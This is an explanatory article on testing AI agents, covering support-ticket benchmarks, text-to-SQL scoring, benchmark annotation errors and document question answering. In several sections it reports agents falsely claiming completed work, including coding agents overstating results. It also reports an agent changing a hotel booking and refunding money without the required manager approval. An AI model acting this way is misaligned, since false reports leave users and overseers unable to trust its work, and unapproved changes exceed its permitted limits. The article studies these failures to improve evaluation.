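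False reports made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the customer also has tools and can see whether a repair worked. Advani suggests this independent check may reduce false reports. But no other domain gave the customer tools, and the telephone tasks had only 15 false reports, so the difference may have another cause. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

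Coding agents make the same mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the run records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to a different place from the one the user was waiting on. Users who challenged claims like this needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort the problem out.

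Yang and colleagues also point out that doing a task and reporting it accurately are separate properties. All four combinations occur:

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The records are right** | The agent adds a quiet-room request to a booking and tells the guest so | The agent creates four to-do files as asked, but reports 14 files in total instead of 10 |
| **The records are wrong** | The agent grants a third payment extension where the policy allows two, and tells the customer that it is the third | The agent leaves Daniel Wright's access unchanged and tells him that it has updated it |

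Comparing the final records with the expected ones catches both cases in the bottom row but not the one at the top right. ThinkingBox checks the reply in only 30 of its 507 tasks, so in the other 477 an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this because using a judge model on every task would make the verdicts less repeatable.

### Wrong ticket, wrong status and unwanted changes

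A false report is easiest to recognise when nothing has changed. Often, though, the agent does change something, and the error is in what it changed. In this table, the wrong ticket and the duplicate are invented examples, and the others come from ThinkingBox runs:

| Failure | What the agent does | Difference from the expected records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ticket | Records a room request on the guest's older ticket about an invoice | One ticket wrongly changed, another wrongly left alone |
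| Duplicate ticket | Opens a new ticket although the guest already has one for the same request | One ticket too many |
| Wrong status | Tells a customer that her ticket about a missing parcel is open, and leaves it open | "Open" instead of "hold" |
| Closed too early | Opens a ticket about a delayed food mixer, then marks it solved while the parcel is still stuck with the carrier | "Solved" instead of "hold" |
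| Extra side effect | Changes a hotel room and refunds money without the approval it needed | Changes to the booking and payments that should not exist |

The customer with the missing parcel had only asked about the status of her ticket. The agent found the ticket and described it correctly, and she thanked it. But the shop's policy is to put such tickets on hold while the carrier investigates, so the agent should have changed the status without being asked. Someone who read only the conversation would probably miss the error.

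The ticket's status is easy to get wrong because a conversation can end before the problem is solved, and an agent that treats the user's goodbye as the end of the job will close the ticket too early. For example, a bank employee whose Wi-Fi kept disconnecting said he would try the suggested steps later that day, and GPT-5.4 correctly put his ticket on hold. In another task, a new employee enrolled in his last two training courses, and the ticket had to stay pending until he finished them.

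Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without that approval, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveller that it was done. The failure isn't visible in the reply, which was true, or in the outcome, which was what the traveller wanted.

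Microsoft then trained the model on other tasks, using the test's pass or fail result as the reward. The trained model left the booking and the payments alone, as required, in all 20 attempts. The agent also had to document the request properly, and one attempt didn't match the expected records because a tag was missing.

### How ThinkingBox runs the quiet-room task

The quiet-room request involves two linked records, a hotel booking and a support ticket that is already open. Microsoft describes a run in six steps:

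1. ThinkingBox loads the task, which consists of the guest's opening message, the starting records, the hotel company's policies, the permitted tools and the test.
2. It creates an isolated session. A program called the Session Proxy starts new server processes for the tools and fills them with the starting records.
3. The agent talks to the simulated guest, which has the booking reference and other private details, and calls the tools through the proxy.
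4. When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox collects the effects, meaning the records as the agent left them, through a function reserved for the test.
5. It runs the test, a short program of assertions, which are conditions that must all hold.
6. It shuts down the server processes, even if the run crashed.

Microsoft gives these records for the task:

| Field | Before the run | Required after the run |
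|---|---|---|
| Booking: special requests | Empty | "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines" |
| Ticket: status | Open | Solved |
| Ticket: resolution action | Not yet set | modification-completed |

The first assertion compares the hash of the final database with the hash of the expected database, as τ²-bench does. If they differ, ThinkingBox lists the mismatched fields, so the tester can see whether the agent failed to update the booking, the ticket or both. An agent that added the request to the booking but left the ticket open would fail.

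Comparing whole databases requires control over details that would otherwise differ between runs, such as times. ThinkingBox runs each task at a fixed simulated time, so the expected ticket in the missing-parcel task can include the time of its last update, to the second. A tester who can't fix the clock has to leave such fields out of the comparison.

For the second assertion, the judge model answers the yes-or-no question about availability. It doesn't have to decide whether the agent added the request, because the first assertion already checks that.

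Li and colleagues include a successful run by GPT-5.4 for the same booking and ticket. The agent asked for the booking reference and email address, found the booking and the open ticket, and updated both. It also told the guest that the hotel couldn't guarantee the room. But it wrote only "quiet room" in the special requests field and never asked the guest about other preferences. The guest's profile mentioned that he liked rooms away from elevators, but the agent didn't add this to the booking.

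The run passed, so its test can't have required the longer text that Microsoft shows. Neither passing nor failing the run is obviously wrong, because the guest did get a quiet-room request, though a less useful one. The agent also wrote a long description in the ticket, which no test author could have predicted word for word. Exact comparison works poorly for fields like these, so a tester has to decide in advance how much variation to allow.

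### Splitting a ticket into checks

One way to verify a ticket record is to choose one of three checks for each field the agent can change. An exact check suits a field where the request and the policy allow only one right value, such as the booking reference, status or refund amount. A rule suits a field where several values are acceptable and a program can recognise them. For example, the priority may be normal or high, the owner may be anyone on the support team, and the tags may come in any order. A judge model is needed only for fields where the meaning matters but the wording can vary.

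This table applies the method to an invented run of the quiet-room task, in which the agent updated the ticket but never changed the booking:

| What the tester checks | What the agent left | Check | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking: special requests | Empty | Rule | One entry asks for a quiet room | **Fail** |
| Ticket: booking reference | BKG-44935348 | Exact | Same as the guest's booking | Pass |
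| Ticket: status | Solved | Exact | Solved | Pass |
| Ticket: resolution action | modification-completed | Exact | modification-completed | Pass |
| Ticket: refund amount | 0 | Exact | 0 | Pass |
| Ticket: priority | High | Rule | Normal or high | Pass |
| Ticket: owner | A support agent | Rule | Anyone on the support team | Pass |
| Ticket: tags | Two tags | Rule | Include "vip-customer", in any position | Pass |
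| Tickets for this booking | One | Rule | No duplicate | Pass |
| All other records | Unchanged | Exact | Same as before the run | Pass |
| Ticket: description | "Added quiet room to the booking" | Judge | Every statement agrees with the records | **Fail** |
| Reply to the guest | Request added, but not guaranteed | Judge | Tells the guest that the room isn't guaranteed | Pass |

Every fixed field of the ticket matches its expected value, so a tester who compared only those fields would pass the run. The status and the resolution action indicate that the booking was changed, but it wasn't. A test of a ticket should therefore always include checking the records that the ticket describes.

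A judge model given only the description can also assess whether the text is clear and plausible, but not whether it is true. The tester has to give it the changed records as well and ask whether the two agree. In Advani's tests, judge models that were given only the conversation did badly at spotting false reports.

A program can take over part of the judge's work by comparing every booking reference, date and amount in the description with the records. The judge then has to check only the statements that contain none of these. A longer reply can be split into separate claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this for coding agents and compares each claim with the run record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report, it found 60%, and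 79% of those it flagged were correct detections. The improvement came from telling the model what kinds of discrepancy to look for and making it give evidence for each judgement.

Like τ-bench, ThinkingBox multiplies the results of its checks, so a single failed check fails the run. An average would be misleading here, because the run in the table passes 10 of its 12 checks, or 83%, and the guest still has no quiet-room request. An agent that passed each of 12 checks 95% of the time, independently, would average 95% but pass all 12 in only about 54% of runs. It makes sense to use the product for the verdict and keep the individual results to show which field to investigate.

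A tester can look for checks that are too loose before running any agent. If the task requires a change, the test should fail on the untouched starting records. It should also fail on the expected records with one important field altered. Li and colleagues checked that their tests reject runs in which the agent does nothing, makes a wrong or extra change, or misses a required one.

### Results on workplace tasks

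ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks from five fictional organisations: an online shop (98 tasks), a hotel company (104), a car insurer (100), the internal IT desk of a bank (104), and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm (101). Microsoft first tested 12 models, whose success rates on a single run ranged from 4.66% for Mistral-Large-3 to 65.36% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues extended this to 18 models, with rates from 0.19% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 66.50% for Claude Opus 5. Microsoft has since added Claude Opus 5.5, which has the highest rate at 67.16%, so even the best agent leaves the wrong result in about one run out of three. The order of the top three is uncertain because the standard errors for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points.

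Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Across 14 models, the average was 59% on the shop tasks, 33% on car insurance and 36–40% on the other three. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of runs in the shop but only 8% in car insurance. The best results on the two IT desks were 71% at the bank, by Claude Opus 5.5, and 66% at the consulting firm, by Claude Opus 5. A score from online retail is therefore not a reliable guide for a company that wants an agent for its own IT desk.

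Microsoft sorted the failed runs into four categories, and Li and colleagues repeated this with a larger set of models:

| Category | Share in the first 12 models | Share in the paper's 14 models | What the run record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors without recovery | 77.5% | 79.9% | An error, an unmet condition or an empty search result, which the agent doesn't overcome |
| Wrong change | 12.1% | 10.3% | A successful tool call that changes the wrong record or enters the wrong value |
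| Poor response | 7.9% | 7.0% | An incomplete, contradictory or premature reply |
| No change attempted | 2.5% | 2.9% | Lookups only, although the task required a change |

A run's category depends on the order in which a program applies the categories. The program checks for an unrecovered tool error first, and a run that has one goes into that category whatever else went wrong. The first category's large share therefore partly reflects the method, and Li and colleagues warn that the categories describe what is visible in a run rather than the cause of the failure. In the case of the delayed food mixer, for example, the agent closed the ticket too early, but the program counted this as a poor response because the run also ended with the fragment "In the meantime?"

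Li and colleagues examined the final records of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. A field had the wrong value in 78% of runs, the agent had made an extra change in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%; a run could count in more than one category. The 25% figure is much higher than the share of runs in which the agent attempted no change, because it also includes runs in which the agent tried and failed, or made one required change and omitted another.

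They also asked how many of these failures would be noticeable without the expected records. In 67% of the failed runs, the agent called at least one tool that changes records, received no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended with a message that asked no question. A company that monitors only these signals would count those runs as finished work.

The scores have some limits. The tasks are synthetic, although Li and colleagues modelled them on confidential cases from real companies. The simulated users are cooperative and never change their minds. Each task has a single right final state, so the benchmark leaves out requests that support staff could reasonably resolve in different ways. Such requests are common in practice, and the three kinds of check matter most for them.

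Other workplace tests from 2026 use similar methods. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has 224 tasks and compares the state of Slack, Box, Google Calendar and the issue tracker Linear before and after each run. Toloka, the company that helped Microsoft build ThinkingBox-Bench, runs a private test of about 1,000 business tasks and compares the results with experts' answers field by field. De la Gueronniere (2026), in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, reports that the best of 18 models reliably finishes about half of the tasks. Toloka sells such tests, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks, but the figure is consistent with ThinkingBox's results.

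*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines 310 run records from agents that diagnose computer outages. The agents often announced success without checking that the problem had gone. Such faulty checking was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the program running an agent shouldn't let it finish until a tool confirms the result, for example by showing that an alert has cleared. For a ticket, the equivalent is to reread the booking before marking the ticket solved.

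De la Gueronniere attributes the failures in Toloka's test to poor comprehension, while most failures in ThinkingBox count as tool errors. Both explanations can apply to the same run. Daniel Wright's request counts as a tool error because the access tool rejected the call, but repeating the call would have led to the same rejection. The agent had to understand that his old access was causing the rejection and remove that access before trying again.

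## SQL queries that run and return the wrong answer

Unlike a booking or ticket agent, an agent that answers questions from a database changes no records, so the tester has to check the rows its query returned. The result is often a single number.

A database stores data in tables. Its schema lists the tables, their columns and the columns that link one table to another. A SQL query specifies which rows to fetch and what to calculate from them. A join combines two tables by matching their rows, for example by attaching each item sold to its order. People who don't know SQL can ask an agent "What is the total value of our orders?", and the agent writes a query, runs it and reports the result in a sentence. Researchers call the translation from question to query "text-to-SQL".

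### A join that counts an order twice

Take an invented shop with two orders. Order A is worth 100 and contains two items, a lamp and a bulb. Order B is worth 50 and contains a rug. The right query reads only the orders table and returns 150:

```
SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders;
```

Suppose the agent also brings in the items table, perhaps because it expects to find the prices there:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.value)
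FROM orders JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id;
```

The join produces one row for each item, so order A appears twice:

| Order | Value | Item |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Lamp |
| A | 100 | Bulb |
| B | 50 | Rug |

The sum is now 250. The query runs without an error, and 250 is a believable total. If every order in the test database had exactly one item, the join would produce one row per order, and the wrong query would pass because it would return the same total as the correct one.

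A hasty fix can pass in the same way. `SUM(DISTINCT orders.value)` adds each different value once, which gives the right answer of 150 here. But if the shop takes another order worth 100, the total leaves it out.

### Where queries go wrong

An agent can fail when it chooses tables and columns, joins them, filters the rows, aggregates them (by counting, adding or averaging) or puts the result into words. The first three examples in this table come from Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, and the last two from Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*:

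| Stage | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Choosing tables and columns | Looked for a commenter's name in the comments table instead of the users table |
| Joining | Reached a school's telephone number by way of the wrong table |
| Filtering | Searched for high schools in the city of Monterey instead of the county |
| Aggregating | Gave one overall number of districts when the question asked for a number for each year |
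| Wording | Received a count of 2,158,897 arrests and reported 2,158,806 |

Mitra and colleagues examined all 153 wrong answers that a simple text-to-SQL system gave to 276 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. In 64.7% of them, the system had linked the question to the wrong column, value, filter or join. In 32.0%, it had found the right data but applied the wrong operation, such as a wrong comparison or total. Only five (3.3%) were wrong because the system produced no usable query or answer. Among 484 wrong answers about athletes' medals, the same three groups made up 53.9%, 43.2% and 2.9%.

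Each failure has one label, for its first error, so later mistakes are probably more common than these shares suggest. The labels also cover only the query, not the sentence an agent writes afterwards.

### Fixing crashes leaves the wrong answers

A query that names a nonexistent column fails with an error that both the agent and the tester can see. How often this happens depends mostly on what the agent knows about the schema. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on 500 questions about a live Oracle database. Without the schema, 97.6% of its queries failed to run, largely because it guessed names, such as `ORDERDATE` for the column `O_ORDERDATE`.

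Mishra and colleagues then gave the model the schema and checked every column name before running a query. Crashes fell to 2.6%, but the model answered only 62.6% of the questions correctly, so about 35% of the queries ran and returned the wrong answer. Most of the remaining failures were on complex questions. The model got 40.7% of those right, compared with 95% or more of the others.

Rao and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure more fully. They built two agents on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked each one 96 questions about 8.6 million crime records from Chicago. The simple agent writes a query, runs it and describes the result. The full agent first rejects questions it classifies as irrelevant. It also has the database check each query before running it. If the check fails, the model receives the error and can retry up to twice.

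Each agent worked with several prompts and answered all the questions five times with each. The table gives the average number of failed questions per run for three of the four prompts:

| Agent | Prompt | No query | Crashed | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One sentence | 0 | 31.6 | 4.8 |
| Simple | Rules for this database | 0 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Simple | Rules and four examples | 0 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
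| Full | One sentence | 8.0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Full | Rules for this database | 8.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Full | Rules and four examples | 8.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

With the one-sentence prompt, a third of the simple agent's queries crashed, mainly because this database requires double quotes around its upper-case column names. Adding rules to the prompt removed nearly all of these crashes, and the full agent's retries repaired all 160 queries that failed the first check. But neither change removed the four to six wrong results per run, because a query that runs gives the agent no error to react to. In one case, an agent reported 23 districts without a homicide when the right number was four.

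The full agent's filter rejected the same eight valid questions in every run, including "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?", because it looked for words on a list that included neither "which" nor "highest". With the three more detailed prompts, the full agent therefore answered fewer questions correctly than the simple agent, averaging 86.8% against 92.2%.

### Right rows, wrong sentence

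An agent can still give a wrong answer after its query returns the right rows. Rao and colleagues collected 849 answers for which the query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399, or 47%, repeated that number exactly. In the arrests example, the model changed the last two digits, which a reader would be unlikely to notice.

The error also disappeared during the study. In the earlier runs, only 17–21% of these answers repeated the number exactly, but all 289 later answers did, although the agents' code hadn't changed. The company hosting the model may have changed something, but Rao and colleagues could not confirm this. Because the results had shifted, they did not compare the two agents on the quality of their answers.

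To catch such errors, Rao and colleagues propose using a program to confirm that every number in the answer appears in the returned rows, a kind of check that also works for a ticket's description. The tester would have to allow for rounding, since "about 2.2 million arrests" is a fair answer to many questions. The check also can't detect omissions, which could occur because the Chicago agents' models received only the first ten rows of each result when they wrote their answers, while the right result could have up to 77.

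### How execution accuracy works

The usual score for text-to-SQL is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the agent's query returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, define the comparison for an agent's query P, a reference query Q and a test database D:

```
match(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, otherwise 0
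EX             = the average of match over all questions
```

Comparing results is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because the same request can be written in many ways in SQL. For example, a query can find the highest value in a column by using MAX, or by sorting the column in descending order and taking the first row. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020), Zhong, Yu and Klein examined a score that compares queries clause by clause. Across 21 systems, it marked correct queries as wrong at an average rate of 2.6%, and at a rate of 8.1% in the worst case.

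A match on one database can still be a coincidence, as in the shop where every order has one item. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that passed without the required `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, because the test database contained none. Zhong and colleagues put the average rate of such false passes at 6.5% across the 21 systems, rising from 3.6% on the easiest questions to 11.0% on the hardest.

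Execution accuracy also produces false fails, because a right answer can come in several layouts. The tester has to decide which differences to ignore, and either choice has a cost:

| Difference | Risk if the test ignores it | Risk if the test counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | Passes a ranking in the wrong order | Fails a right list in a different order |
| Repeated rows | Passes a list that contains order A twice | Fails a right list if the question didn't say whether to remove repeats |
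| Column order | Passes a table with home and away scores swapped | Fails a right table with its columns rearranged |
| Extra columns | Passes an answer padded with irrelevant data | Fails a query that returns the oldest person's age as well as the name |
| Ties | Passes one name when the user wanted everyone in first place | Fails a query that returns a different one of two equal winners |

Benchmarks differ in how they treat repeated rows and ties. The formula above compares sets, so it ignores repeated rows, while Rao and colleagues count them. BIRD has accepted queries both with and without tied results since July 2023, according to the benchmark's site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

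One solution is to calculate several scores. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses three versions of execution accuracy: a strict one, one that ignores column order, and one that also allows extra columns. The differences between the scores show how many failures concern only the layout.

In the Chicago study, a program that allowed differences in row order, but rejected extra or reordered columns, passed 73.5% of responses. A judge model then reviewed the results that didn't match and accepted enough of them to raise the figure to 85.5%. The true figure is uncertain because nobody has checked the judge's decisions and the judge saw at most 20 rows of each result.

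Layout can also make a prompt look better than it is. When Rao and colleagues added four examples to the simple agent's rules, exact matches rose from 77.3% to 83.5%, but accuracy as scored by the judge fell from 93.1% to 91.5%. The examples probably taught the model which columns to return without helping it get more answers right.

Measuring execution accuracy requires a reference query, and *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from real users arrive without one. A company that wants to measure its agent's execution accuracy on live questions has to sample them and pay someone to write the reference queries.

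### Databases that expose wrong queries

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for all pairs of queries, so methods for catching false passes look for a database on which the two queries return different results.

Zhong and colleagues run each query on several databases and call the resulting score test-suite accuracy. They prepare the databases in four steps:

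1. They make small changes to the reference query, one at a time, such as replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34" or removing a condition. This gives an average of 94 neighbour queries, most of which are wrong.
2. A program generates 1,000 random databases that fit the schema. It includes values from the reference query and values close to them, such as people aged 34 and 35.
3. The program keeps a database only if it separates the reference query from a neighbour that the databases kept so far could not.
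4. The agent's query passes if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database kept, which is 42 on average.

The benchmark's original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the reference query. With the generated databases, that fell to less than 1%. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that passed their test but failed the clause-by-clause comparison, and all 100 were correct. Running all the reference queries takes about 75 minutes with the extra databases, compared with just over one minute without them.

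This method would almost certainly catch the faulty join, because the program assigns items to orders at random, so some orders get several items and others get none. It is less reliable when two queries differ only in a rare case. For example, the data can only separate "younger than average" from "no older than average" if it includes someone of exactly average age. Random data can also break rules that people take for granted. In a table of basketball results, the program may generate a game that team A won with the lower score, and then mark a sensible query wrong because it finds the winner by comparing scores.

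*SynSQL*, by Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), builds a test database from the question instead of the reference query. One language model picks the relevant tables and columns, another fills them with data, and a third criticises the data and can ask for up to three rounds of improvement. A query passes only if its results match those of the reference query on both the original database and the new one. This stricter test lowered the scores of ten systems by roughly 3 to 14 percentage points. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 on 135 difficult questions, from 54 right answers (40.0%) to 35 (25.9%).

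However, some of these new databases are weak tests. On about 18% of the BIRD questions, the reference query returned no rows from the new database, and a wrong query can easily match that result by also returning nothing.

A third approach, used by SpotIt, is to turn both queries into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then searches for a small database on which the queries return different results. If one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`, a database with a single row whose id is 2 is enough. If the solver finds no such database, the queries are equivalent on all databases up to the chosen size, though they may still differ on larger ones.

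For the shop, the smallest such database has one order and no items. The right query returns the order's value, but the join returns no rows to add up. If the shop's rules guarantee that every order has an item, the tester has to give the solver that rule as a constraint. The solver would then find a database with one order and two items.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten text-to-SQL methods on BIRD, and the methods' accuracy fell by 11.3–14.2% compared with the official test. The drops are larger than SynSQL's on the same benchmark, though the systems tested were partly different. One would expect larger drops because SpotIt's solver searches separately for a difference between each pair of queries.

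A language model is less reliable than a solver at checking whether two queries can return different results. In *The Stochastic Shift*, a model asked to imagine a database on which the two queries would differ wrongly rejected about 32% of the correct queries. A judge model can still be wrong when it is given the actual results. One accepted a query that removed duplicates when the task required keeping them, because the query returned the same rows with or without that step.

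A tester with one database and no solver can do much of this by hand, by adding rows on which common mistakes change the result:

| Mistake | Data that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The join counts an order twice | An order with two items |
| The join loses an order | An order with no items |
| "At least 100" becomes "more than 100" | An order worth exactly 100 |
| The query counts orders instead of customers | A customer with two orders |
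| The query sorts numbers as text | The values 9 and 10 |
| The query returns only one of several top orders | Two orders that share the highest value |

### When the reference query is wrong

All of these methods measure agreement with the reference query, so they can't show which of two differing queries is right. A mistake in the reference query often caused the disagreements that SpotIt found. One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude two codes for normal results, "-" and "+-", but it combines the two conditions in a way that gives the second no effect. All ten text-to-SQL methods wrote queries that were not equivalent to it. The problem was hidden because the faulty query happens to return the same date as a correct one on BIRD's own database.

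*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, January 2026) examines how common annotation errors are in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of BIRD questions, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark with large company-style databases. An AI agent first examined every example by running its own queries. Two people independently checked each example it flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The team then searched the same databases for more errors of the same kinds.

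They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples, or 52.8%. An earlier audit by the company Arcwise had found 161. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they examined the 121 examples (out of 547) that had public reference queries, and 76 of these, or 62.8%, contained errors. One example can have several kinds of error, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%:

| Kind of error | Share of faulty BIRD examples | Share of faulty Spider examples | Example |
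|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | 29% | 49% | Latitude and longitude in the wrong order |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 58% | 58% | A join that repeats rows, with nothing to remove the repeats |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 11% | 12% | Treating "K-12" as grades 1 to 12 |
| Ambiguous question | 30% | 24% | A "doctor's diagnosis" that could come from either of two tables |

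The reference query with swapped coordinates is for a question about the weather within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Its function expects the longitude first, but the query gives the latitude first, so it looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. An agent that used the correct order would fail the test.

The K-12 error is in a hint that BIRD gives the agent with the question. The question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, and the hint equates those grades with K-12. But K-12 includes kindergarten, so the reference query counts children whom the question excludes. An agent passes if it follows the hint and may fail if it correctly excludes kindergarten.

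At least 37% of the BIRD examples and 48% of the Spider examples have a fault other than an ambiguous question, which not everyone would call an error. The Spider figure is for the queries as of August 2025, and the benchmark's team updated them that October.

To measure how much the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu also drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's larger development set and found that 48 needed correction. They corrected 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and some examples needed more than one change. For six questions they added data to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass. One of these questions asks for the slowest lap in a race, and its reference query sorted lap times as text. That gave the right answer only because every lap took less than ten minutes. They added an 11-minute lap, which a text sort places before a two-minute lap.

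They then ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. The agents moved by five ranks on average and by up to nine:

| Agent | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

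CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it passed 26 questions it had previously failed. For 12 of these, Jin and Zhu had corrected only the reference query, and CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one in 11, so the old test had marked correct answers wrong. In five cases the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. For the other 14 questions, Jin and Zhu had also corrected the question or hint, so part of the improvement came from clearer instructions. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had twice left out the same `DISTINCT` as the annotators and lost credit once the corrected reference queries included it.

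The corrections changed the ranking more than the small sample alone can explain. With only 100 questions, each is worth a percentage point, so agents with similar scores change places easily. Even so, the ranking on the 100 original questions was close to the ranking on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. After correction, the correlation between the old and new rankings on the same 100 questions was only 0.32. Anyone choosing an agent from the BIRD leaderboard should therefore test the leading candidates on their own data, with reference queries that a second person has checked.

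### Current scores

Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the BIRD benchmark in June 2026 with an execution accuracy of 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Human data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD. Errors in the reference queries affect the human score too, so it isn't a reliable ceiling. BIRD keeps its official test questions private, so outsiders can't check whether they contain as many errors as the public ones.

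Scores on Spider 2.0-Snow have risen much faster. In late May 2026, a system called Native mini led the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* with 90.31%, followed by a joint entry from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.28% and ByteDance's ByteBrain-Agent with 84.10%. An early agent using OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.58%. The benchmark's databases average about 800 columns, so finding the right ones is a large part of the task. CHESS, which shared first place on the corrected BIRD questions, solved only 1.28% of the Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with the older model GPT-4o.

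It is unclear how much of the rise comes from better queries. XLANG Lab published the expected answers to all the questions in December 2024, so developers can adjust their systems to match them, including on requirements that the questions don't mention. Jin and Zhu found seven questions that an agent could pass only by removing quotation marks from its output, which the questions didn't specify. The benchmark's team has also corrected its scoring since then. For comparison, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ProSPy*, reached 60.51% with Claude Opus 4.5, using a single attempt per question and no voting among several answers.

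Newer benchmarks are getting closer to the work agents do for real users. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a 2026 successor to BIRD, has 600 tasks with ambiguous requests and follow-up questions. The agent can question a simulated user or explore the database before it answers. Some tasks require it to add, change or delete records, and for these a tester can check the final state of the database, as with bookings and tickets.

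## Misread documents and unfaithful summaries

Contracts, scanned reports and spreadsheets are harder for an agent to read than a database because they share no schema and the same figure can appear in several versions. If the user wants a single number, a tester can still compare the agent's answer with the expected one, as in the SQL tests. But a summary can be correctly worded in many ways, so the tester has to compare its meaning with the document's.

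An agent can also go wrong before it writes anything, while turning the file into text, searching for the relevant passages, reading them or working out an answer. An early mistake carries through to the final answer, which rarely shows where the mistake began. Similar errors occur with tool results. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs as one of four classes of agent failure.

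### Finding and reading the right page

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, a series of official reports that fills 89,000 pages. The bulletins are full of large tables, and those from before 1996 are scans. For one question, an agent has to calculate the difference between US defence spending in 1940 and in 1953, corrected for inflation, by finding monthly figures in two bulletins and looking up a price index on the web. Nearly all the answers are numbers, so a program can check them, and by default it allows no numerical error.

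Databricks tested each agent in four ways. The agent received either the whole collection or only the pages it needed, and it received them either as PDF files or as text that Databricks' own software had extracted. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model | All bulletins, PDF | All bulletins, extracted text | Right pages, PDF | Right pages, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
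| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

The comparison roughly shows where each agent fails. Clean text helped GPT-5.4 about as much as having the right pages did (20 points against 19), while the right pages helped Claude Opus 4.6 about twice as much as clean text (13 points against 6). A company that uses GPT-5.4 might therefore start by improving its text extraction, and one that uses Claude Opus 4.6 might start with search. Databricks sells the extraction software, so it has an interest in showing that clean text helps, but having the right pages also helped with ordinary PDFs.

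The best agent got about a third of the questions wrong even when it had the right pages in clean text. Most of the remaining mistakes came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, and others from taking a value from the wrong row or column. Databricks deliberately made the questions hard by moving those that two earlier agents had both answered correctly into a separate, easier set.

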